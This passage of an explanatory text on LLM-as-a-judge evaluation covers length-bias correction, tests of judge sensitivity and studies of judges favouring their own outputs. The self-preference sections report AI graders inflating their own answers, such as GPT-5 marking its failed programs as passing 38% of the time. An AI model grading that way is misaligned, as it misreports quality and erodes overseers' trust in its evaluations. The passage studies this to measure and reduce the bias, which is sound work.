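AlpacaEval and Arena fit one quality term per model rather than one per answer, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them. A change in θ can offset a change in c only if the two cancel exactly on every prompt, which usually isn't possible with one term per model. Suppose the new version's answers are 50 words longer on half the prompts and 150 words longer on the rest. Lowering c by δ per word and raising the new version's θ by 100δ leaves the average prediction about the same, but overestimates the new version's chances of winning on the first half and underestimates them on the second, so the two settings fit the data differently. If the new version's answers were always exactly 100 words longer, the two changes would cancel on every prompt. With two versions, all the evidence about c therefore comes from how the length gap varies across prompts.

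However, a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. Suppose each extra unit of length adds g to an answer's real quality and c to the judge's bias. The regression then estimates only the sum, g + c. Giving each system a single quality term lets the regression estimate this total effect of length, but not how much of it is bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of style control, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Arena gives a similar warning about its later control for sentiment.

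The length-controlled score therefore estimates what the verdicts would be if the answers were equally long. It helps spot a model that wins by padding its answers, but it also penalises a model whose extra length is worth reading.

### When the correction helps

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on answers whose quality they knew. They built sets of 30 overviews of the Moon from true and false statements, and exactly five overviews in each set were fully correct. About half of the overviews also had authoritative-sounding clauses with no content, and the presence of these clauses was almost uncorrelated with quality. They measured top-5 recall, the share of the five correct overviews that ranked in the top five.

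| Judge | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

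The top five judges in the table gained 0.20 to 0.32. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen, which each judged ten sets, were statistically significant on their own. The last seven judges already had perfect scores, so they could not improve, and each judged only one to three sets. A perfect score doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, because a large enough gap in quality outweighs a moderate bias.

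These conditions suited the correction because elaboration was almost unrelated to quality. In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between true quality and the feature grew, and it did harm once the correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. The threshold was lowest when the bias was weak or there were only 15 answers, and highest when the bias was strong. With no bias, the correction lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79.

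Real data show both outcomes. On SummEval, where people tend to rate longer summaries higher, the correction lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On one of LLMBar's adversarial subsets, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, but the longer answer was right only 13% of the time. A correction for length and formatting raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. Xu and colleagues fitted that correction to human labels, so the result supports correcting for length on this subset but doesn't show that a correction would work without labels.

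### Using trusted labels to decide

No one can compute the correlation between length and true quality without knowing the true quality. A small set of trusted labels can still show whether the correction brings the ranking closer to the truth:

1. Collect trusted verdicts on some of the answer pairs, preferably from people. A stronger judge is cheaper but may share the bias.
2. Fit the regression to the ordinary judge's verdicts twice, with and without the surface feature.
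3. Count how many of the trusted verdicts each ranking agrees with.
4. Use the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with more of them.

Xu and colleagues call this a gate and tested it on 60 sets of answers with 100 random draws of labels each:

| Trusted labels | Correction used when it would help | Wrong uses in 6,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 |
| 10 | 34% | 0 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 |
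| 40 | 59% | 0 |
| 60 | 51% | 0 |

Even with zero errors on 60 sets, the true error rate could be as high as 6% of sets. According to the paper, a tie is enough to switch the correction on. Ties should be common with five labels, so under that rule two wrong uses in 6,000 would be surprisingly few. The experiment probably used a stricter rule. Requiring a clear win before switching the correction on is safer.

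The gate is better at preventing harm from the correction than at preserving its benefit. On the sets where correction helps, average recall was 0.76 with the gate using 40 labels, compared with 0.85 when the correction was always applied. Only pairs that the two rankings order differently can show which ranking is better, so a team should learn more from the same number of labels by choosing those pairs.

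Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one set. The team can reuse the decision for later evaluations with the same judge, feature and kind of task. If the kind of task changes, the team needs new labels, because length that is padding in factual answers may be useful detail in tutorials.

### Comparing the same content at two lengths

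A team that can rewrite the answers can measure the bias directly. Xu and colleagues call this a paired rendering design, and it works like this:

1. Write a terse and an elaborated version of each answer, with the same claims in both.
2. Have the judge compare the versions in both orders, including each answer's own two versions with each other.
3. Fit the Bradley-Terry model with one θ for both versions of an answer. The data now determine c.
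4. Compare the answers by their θ. For other answers with the same kind of elaboration, subtract c from the apparent quality of the elaborated ones.

When the judge compares two versions of the same answer, θ cancels. The log-odds that the elaborated version wins are c + κ if it comes first and c − κ if it comes second, so their average is c. Suppose the elaborated version wins 80% of the time when shown first and 55% when shown second. The log-odds are then 1.39 and 0.20, so c is about 0.8 and κ is about 0.6. If the same bias applies to the long answer in the earlier example, its quality is 0.2, and the short answer is better.

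This removes the ambiguity because the two versions share one θ but differ in x, so adding δx to θ would give the same content two quality values. Xu and colleagues collected such verdicts from four open-weight judges and analysed them both ways. With a separate θ for each version, moving c by up to 1 in either direction did not change the log-likelihood, a measure of fit. With a shared θ, the same move changed it by up to 10.8 with 8 answers and 172.7 with 40. A drop of about 2 is usually enough to reject a value of c, so even 8 answers were informative.

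The padding test from the protocol for probing a judge is a small version of this design. In both, the longer answers must be checked for new content, which would inflate c. The value of c applies only to the kind of length tested. GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer with authoritative-sounding elaboration in every pair where both answers had the same content, while obvious filler counted against an answer. The design also works for formatting.

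Another option is to make the answers equally long before the judge sees them, as Zarei and colleagues did with their summaries. Asking for a length wasn't enough, since the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 7% for GLM-4.5-Air to 60% for GPT-OSS-120b. A program therefore counted the words and sent each draft back with the size of the error until it fit, for up to 100 attempts. Only 4 of 800 summaries never fit. On average, the winning summary had been 13 or 14 words longer than the losing one, and the program reduced this gap to about one word. Judges still slightly favoured the longer summary, but a difference of one word is unlikely to be the reason. Equalising the lengths removes most of the length effect without a regression, but the judge then scores answers that users will never see, since the released model will write at its natural length.

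## Testing whether a judge favours its own outputs

Correcting a judge's scores for length and formatting doesn't remove every source of unfairness. The judge may also show self-preference, which is the extra credit it gives its own outputs compared with equally good outputs from other models. A high rate of picking its own answers isn't enough to show self-preference, because those answers may be better.

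Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but its answers also had by far the best average rank across all the judges. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, and its answers had the worst average rank. To separate quality from self-preference, Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

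rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other judges rank an answer 4.2 on average and its author ranks it third, the bias is 1.2 positions.

| Judge | Competitors ranked below its own answer | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
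| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 |
| Average of all eight | | +1.22 |

All eight judges, including Qwen, had a positive bias. However, this shows only that each judge ranks its own answers higher than the panel does. If GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers correctly and the other judges undervalue them, its bias of 2.94 positions reflects better judgment. A blinded review by physicians could help settle this, but it was not yet complete.

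### Does the judge recognise its own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges prefer their own texts because they recognise them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and answered separately which was better and which was its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy. Human raters chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred its own summaries more strongly than the raters did.

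After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The fine-tuned models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A judge could pick the more familiar text both when asked which summary it wrote and when asked which is better.

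Labels alone can create a preference. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the other model's summary when Panickssery and colleagues falsely labelled it as the judge's own. The labels had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having judges score models' selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source, but they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

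Model names seem to matter less. When Ansari and colleagues labelled the answers to 200 questions with the names of the models that wrote them, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Perhaps some judges can't identify their own model name. A judge's prompt should still leave out phrases such as "your previous answer".

### Does the judge prefer familiar wording?

A judge might favour its own answers without recognising them, simply because it prefers predictable text. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a given model:

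perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model's perplexity on a text is lower when the model gives a higher probability to each token after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every probability is 0.1, it is 10. Models mostly write tokens to which they give a high probability, so a judge's own answers usually have a low perplexity under that judge. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. If low perplexity fully explains self-preference, a judge should favour another model's answer as much as its own when both have the same perplexity.

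Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, checked this on tasks including coding, where running a program shows whether it passes a test. They measured self-preference as a ratio:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge marks as passes / the same share for unrelated models' failures

Nine open-weight judges graded outputs, which Pombal and colleagues then sorted into four groups by perplexity. In the group with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means no self-preference) was still 1.48 for coding, though only 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. The coding result suggests that perplexity doesn't fully explain self-preference, but the test is weak because the judges' own outputs rarely fell outside the lowest group and may still have had the lowest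 perplexity within it.

### Comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted ones

Trusted verdicts can show which answer deserved to win. Wataoka and colleagues used human preferences as these verdicts and measured self-preference with a definition of fairness called equal opportunity. They took how often the judge picks the answer people preferred when the judge wrote it, and subtracted how often it does so when another model wrote it. If these rates are 90% and 60%, the judge's self-preference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

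Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the human judges with three LLMs from other families, which they called gold judges. Their bias score is how often a judge prefers its own answers minus how often the gold judges prefer those same answers. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, and the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's score was therefore −2.2 points, although its 52.3% win rate alone would have suggested a slight bias towards itself. In a check on 100 pairs, the gold judges' verdict matched a human verdict 74% of the time.

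Both methods can mistake poor judgment for self-preference. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. A small model could get such a high score by judging at random. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the time, it would still pick them 50% of the time, which gives a score of 42 points without any self-preference.

A judge that guesses at random shows no bias on the equal-opportunity measure, because both rates would be 50%. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be bad at grading it, which is a more common weakness, and its verdicts will then be less accurate on the pairs where its own answer was worse. Even without favouring its own outputs, such a judge could produce the 90% and 60% in the example.

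### Using another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this weakness. They take questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, then find other models whose answers to the same questions are also worse than the reference. The judge compares each losing answer with the reference in both orders. For each question x, the calculation is:

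Δ(x) = s(own losing answer) − s(another model's losing answer)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the losing answer over the reference, averaged over the two answer orders. If several other models lost, the second term is the average of s over their answers. The mean of Δ measures how much more likely the judge is to vote for its own losing answers than for those of other models, and a t-test checks whether this difference could be due to chance. If a question is hard for the judge, it should do about equally badly on both comparisons, so the effect of difficulty cancels.

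The table shows some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two:

| Judge | Dataset | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for another model's losing answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
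| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B was apparently guessing regardless of who wrote the answer. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's apparent self-preference also disappears with the control. (The paper's text gives 49% and 3.2% for this model, which contradicts its table.) More than half of Gemma-2-9B's original figure remains, so the control doesn't explain away self-preference in general.

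The paper's abstract and introduction describe its headline figure, 89.6%, differently. In the abstract, it seems to be the share of all self-preference covered by the statistically significant results. In the introduction, it is the average share accounted for by judges' uncertainty. The results are closer to the introduction's description. The paper's table gives the percentage drop from the original figure to the excess for each judge and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, the drop is (39.1 − 6.8) / 39.1, or 82.6%. The drop averages 89.6% over 50 of the 54 combinations, excluding four on news summaries, and 93.5% over all 54.

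This average is slightly too favourable to the judges because a negative excess counts as a drop of more than 100% and offsets smaller drops elsewhere. Capping each drop at 100% lowers the average for the 50 combinations to about 85%. The excess was still statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations, and some of the others had too few questions to detect a moderate bias. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points, but with only 29 questions the p-value was 0.051.

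Two answers that both lose to the reference aren't necessarily equally bad. If the judge's own answer is only slightly worse than the reference and the other model's is much worse, the judge is justified in favouring its own somewhat more often. This matters most on open-ended tasks such as AlpacaEval, where LLMs decided which answers lost. A judge may also repeat a mistake from its own answer when grading, and so accept that mistake from any model. To account for this, Roytburg and colleagues restricted the control to other models' answers with the same error, and reported consistent but noisier results.

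A newer judge, GPT-5, did much worse on a similar test. In Pombal and colleagues' coding task, when GPT-5's own programs had failed a test, it wrongly marked the result as a pass 38.0% of the time, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs. Part of this 20-fold difference arises because strong models' errors are harder to spot. But when the researchers counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, the ratio was still 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 for GPT-OSS-120b and 12.3 for Qwen3-235B.

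GPT-5 may have misinterpreted a problem in the same way when writing the program and when grading it. That would be a correlated error rather than favouritism, but it would inflate the score just as much. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than expected from its general leniency. This result is less certain than the one for coding because the reference was a majority vote of five other LLMs.

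### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare answers of roughly equal quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs in both orders:

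bias = share of pairs on which it picks its own answer in both orders − share of pairs by other models on which it picks a designated answer in both orders

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 30.7 points (74.1% − 43.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, at −22.9 points (19.3% − 42.2%). Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference.

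Stronger models weren't reliably less biased. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both identified the better answer in 82% of pairs with a large quality gap, but their biases were 2.4 and 22.6 points. Chen and colleagues had concluded that larger models are less biased, but their score counts random guessing as self-preference, which makes small models look more biased.

The subtraction in the formula doesn't remove a judge's general preferences for a style or length, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. The baseline includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that writes lists and favours lists from any model would still appear to favour itself.

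The definition of equal quality is also shaky, because it depends on two LLM judges. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the largest gap that counts as equal, and their rank correlation was only 0.658. Averaging the two scores reduces the noise, but many "equal" pairs must still differ in quality. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and the automatic labels matched their groupings on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher.

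Errors that the two scoring judges share are a bigger problem than noise. If both undervalue LongCat's answers, the pairs they rate as equal will include some in which LongCat's answer is better, and LongCat will look biased for choosing it. Gemini could also overrate the two Gemma models in the study, since Google makes all three. That would make the Gemma models' measured self-preference too low.

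The paper also tests a remedy. The judge picks the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on most of these criteria is chosen. For the four models with the strongest self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average for the other three was below 20%. The method is easy to try, but on average it leaves most of the bias in place, and the results don't show how it would affect less biased judges.

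### Preference for related models

A judge may be biased even if it didn't write any of the answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges favoured student models trained on text generated by an LLM related to the judge. The judge and that LLM could be the same model, one could inherit from the other, or they could belong to the same family.

Ansari and colleagues included two models from each family. On average, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. In half of these cases, the judge was ranking its own answer, and the paper says that its analysis can't separate self-preference from preference for the sibling. The averages still allow a rough estimate. Let o be the advantage a judge gives its own answer and s the advantage it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. Then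 (o + s)/2 = 1.27. The earlier average of 1.22 compares a judge with all seven others, including the sibling, so o − s/7 = 1.22. If every pairing counts equally, o ≈ 1.4 and s ≈ 1.2, so most of the apparent self-preference in this experiment extended to the sibling model.

If a judge favours two versions of a model equally, its preference has little effect on a comparison between them. The preference can skew the comparison when it differs between versions, for example if a team trained only the new version on answers written by the judge. The new version may then score higher because it writes more like the judge.

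Scoring both versions with an unrelated judge is a useful check. If the score rises from 7.4 to 7.8 with the related judge and from 7.1 to 7.2 with the unrelated one, up to 0.3 points of the rise could be due to the judge's relationship to the model. The difference may also arise because the judges use the scale differently. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, adjust for this when 12 models score one another's image captions. They rescale the scores each judge gave to the same mean and spread, then do the same for the scores each captioning model received. After this, every model still rated its own captions higher than the judges did on average, and some model families favoured their own members. The method needs many judges, and it measures disagreement with the other judges rather than error.

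A panel of judges from several model families also helps. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following task but didn't eliminate it.

### What judge-free metrics add

Judge-free metrics can show whether the new version has become more like the judge. The team has the judge answer the same 200 prompts, then compares each version's answers with the judge's on word overlap, the rate of headings and lists, or embeddings trained to capture style. If the judge's weights are available, the team can also calculate each answer's perplexity under the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings linking judges' preferences to perplexity and to functional similarity between models.

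If both versions are equally close to the judge, self-preference is a less likely reason for the rise in score. If the new version is closer, the result is ambiguous, because a good judge probably also writes good answers, so becoming more like it could be an improvement. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the prompt that precedes the answer and stock phrases lower it. Many hosted models don't provide probabilities for text they didn't generate, and perplexity computed with a different model instead may not reflect what is familiar to the judge.

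Answer length does not reliably predict self-preference. On the coding task, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. But on the physicians' questions, judges showed less self-preference when their own answers were longer than usual.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. The self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Style may be the reason, but a strong model can also correct weak answers while rewriting them. If that brings the two models' answers closer in quality, the gold win rate moves towards 50%, and even a judge that guesses at random would get a smaller self-preference score. Chen and colleagues report that the rewriting barely changed the meaning, but a small correction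 can decide which answer is better.

A team can run the same test by having a model unrelated to the judge rewrite both versions' answers in one style, then having the judge score them again. If the gap between the versions shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1, the original wording probably accounted for much of the gap. Before trusting that result, the team should compare a sample of answers with their rewrites to check that the rewriting didn't correct errors or drop details.

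## Testing whether a judge notices changes that matter

A judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 would pass every bias test described so far. Padding, headings and answer order would never change its score, and it would give its own answers no extra credit. But it would also give 7 to a completely wrong answer. A useful judge has to change its score when the quality of an answer changes, and checking this needs a separate test.

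### Invariance and sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* measures both invariance (S), which is how often the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the construct being judged, and sensitivity (R), which is how often the verdict changes after an edit that alters the construct.

An edit can change one construct while preserving another. For example, a more formal tone can make an answer less friendly without changing its accuracy. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it matters, because replacing "some" with "all" can make a claim false, and rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. Edits in the sensitivity test should be minimal, meaning that they change only one relevant property. Otherwise, a change in the judge's score may be due to something else, such as length.

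A useless judge can get a perfect result on either measure:

| Judge | S | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changes its verdict after any edit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin between two verdicts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ideal judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

S + R − 1 is 1 for the ideal judge and 0 for all three useless ones, so the paper goes too far when it argues that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. A better reason to report both S and R is that the two errors have different consequences. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.35 misses most real changes, and a judge with 0.65 on both reacts to about a third of the irrelevant ones, but both get 0.30 on the combined measure.

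Testing only whether a judge ignores irrelevant changes can favour the worse judge. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on MT-Bench conversations with two kinds of edit: some that shouldn't affect the score and some that made the answers worse. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, changed its score after only 2% to 3% of the irrelevant edits, compared with about 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But it lowered its score for only 47% to 53% of the worsened answers, compared with 65% to 69% for DeepSeek.

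### Claims that go beyond their evidence

The main experiment in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested how well seven judges in four domains assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three annotators then saw each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original, and said which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. An edit type counted only if the annotators agreed at least 75% of the time. The final set had 246 edits that changed the construct and 96 that preserved it.

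Human verdicts were necessary because the checking model had the same weakness as the judges. In an earlier version, that model decided whether an edit had made the claim too strong. It rejected all 12 edits that strengthened the wording, each time noting the change but judging that it didn't matter. Leaving the decision to the model would have removed the edits that models tend to overlook from the test and made the judges look more sensitive than they are.

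Each judge graded the claims on a scale, and the researchers chose a cut-off for turning grades into verdicts. Moving the cut-off trades S against R, so they compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90. The last two columns split R by whether the edit widened the claim's scope or strengthened its wording:

| Judge | S | R | R, scope | R, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
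| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. All seven are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current judges may do better. The 94.5% figure also somewhat overstates how well the judges ignore irrelevant edits, because it covers only changes to formatting, register and clause order. The two edit types that lengthened sentences were excluded because the annotators couldn't agree on whether they preserved the meaning.

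Suppose the evidence supports the claim "The method may improve performance in this basin." Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim's scope, while changing "may improve" to "improves" strengthens the wording but leaves the scope unchanged. The judges noticed 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges noticed a larger share of the scope edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the gap was only 0.3 points. Edit length doesn't explain the gap, which appeared both when edits lengthened the sentence and when they shortened it.

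The detection rates for the two groups overlap, however. Judges noticed 37.9% of edits that removed a condition (a strength edit), but only 29.9% of those that widened the population (a scope edit). They did worst on removed hedges, at 21.0%. If a team's new version drops a necessary hedge from 20% of its answers, a judge like these would react to about 4% of the answers, and the average score would hardly change. Counting hedges per 100 words could reveal the drop, but it can't show whether the hedges were necessary.

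High accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice degraded ones either. On grade-school mathematics problems, Hassell and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna judged at least 96% of unedited answers correctly but detected only 41% of the degradations written by Qwen 3.8 Max and 55% of those written by Kimi K3. A language model checked these edits, so some of the misses may come from faulty edits rather than faulty judgments. The detection rate also differed between the two writers, so it depends on the test set as well as the judge.

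### When surface features predict the labels

Comparing a judge with human labels should expose poor sensitivity, but it may fail to if surface features predict the labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested this with simple classifiers that never see the question or the evidence. One reads only the word count, one reads ten counts and rates such as digits and hedges, and one reads short runs of characters. They learned from part of each label set, then predicted which of two answers the remaining labels favoured:

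| Label set | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The paper reports this range, 55% to 67%, for five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and so has no result for pairs.

GPT-4's 85% agreement with human votes on MT-Bench looks less impressive next to the surface-feature classifier's 67.4% than next to the 50% expected from guessing. A judge that agreed with people on every pair the classifier gets right and guessed on the rest would match 0.674 + 0.326 × 0.5, or about 84% of the votes. GPT-4 may not judge that way, but the overall agreement figure isn't enough to rule it out. Agreement on the pairs where surface features point to the wrong answer is more informative, and a team can calculate it separately.

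A label can be correct even if surface features predict it, since the longer answer may be better. The classifiers also learned quirks of particular datasets. In the two cases where the researchers could train on one dataset and test on another, kappa was only 0.157 and 0.109.

Controlling for one feature can leave judges another shortcut. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from succeeding by picking the longer answer, but picking the shorter one is right on 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench, the hardest set to predict, presents each pair in three styles.

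### Does the judge follow its rubric?

A judge may also miss a change because it gives too little weight to the rubric. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. They had Mistral-7B reverse the meaning of a criterion for each conversation, then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge the same answer against both versions of the criterion. Its verdict flipped as expected in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama.

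These low figures are hard to interpret, because in most of the other cases (82.4% and 64.7% of the totals) the judge failed the answer on both versions. That can be correct. If the original criterion is "recommends ibuprofen" and the reversed one is "advises against ibuprofen", an answer that never mentions ibuprofen fails both. Passing an answer on both versions would be a clearer mistake, and the judge did so in only 0.8% and 3.1% of cases.

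Bagaria and colleagues also kept the rubric the same and changed the answer, using one answer written to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The judge got both right on 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong on 17.8%. This is better evidence of poor sensitivity, but the judge is small and old, and Mistral-7B, which wrote the answers, may not always have followed its instructions.

Newer judges respond to their rubrics. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five judges, including GPT-5.6-sol, decide whether AI agents had behaved safely. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". Rewording the policy without changing its meaning raised the share of changed verdicts by at most 10.4 percentage points over repeating the same prompt, and for GPT-5.6-sol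 it caused no extra changes on average. These figures show that judges react much more strongly to meaningful policy changes than to meaningless ones, although the paper concludes that they react about equally to both.

Some judges are noisy, so each edit needs to be compared with a repeated run. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reversed the numbers on a rating scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and then converted the scores back. On SummEval, when the scale stayed the same, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 86.2% of the time. Between the original and reversed scales, the scores matched 80.8% of the time for Gemma and 81.9% for GPT-5.4. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4, although the two judges would have looked equally robust without the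 repeated runs.

A judge can also miss a flaw because of its rubric. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in security reports and had Claude models grade them. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a free-form verdict, it passed every report that omitted a security problem, because it had no instruction to check for completeness. With a checklist of six handwritten questions, it caught every flawed report and still passed 96% of the correct ones.

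A model-written checklist caught every flaw too, but passed only 4% of the correct reports because it required content that the task didn't require. Test sets of mostly flawed answers hide this problem. Another model-written checklist passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a set that is 90% flawed, but 52% on a balanced one.

Some rubrics ask for a score on each criterion and then an overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether the verdict follows from those scores, using 500 questions and this regression:

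overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + remainder

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The criteria left 26.2% of the variation in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's figure rose to about 90%.

Some of the unexplained variation has causes other than poor rubric adherence. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question, while the regression gives each criterion the same weight on every question. A judge that sensibly put more weight on correctness in mathematics would therefore leave some variation unexplained. The program also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't read a reply. Even a close fit would be weak evidence of adherence, because a judge could reach its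 overall verdict first and then fill in criterion scores to match.

### Judges can register more than they report

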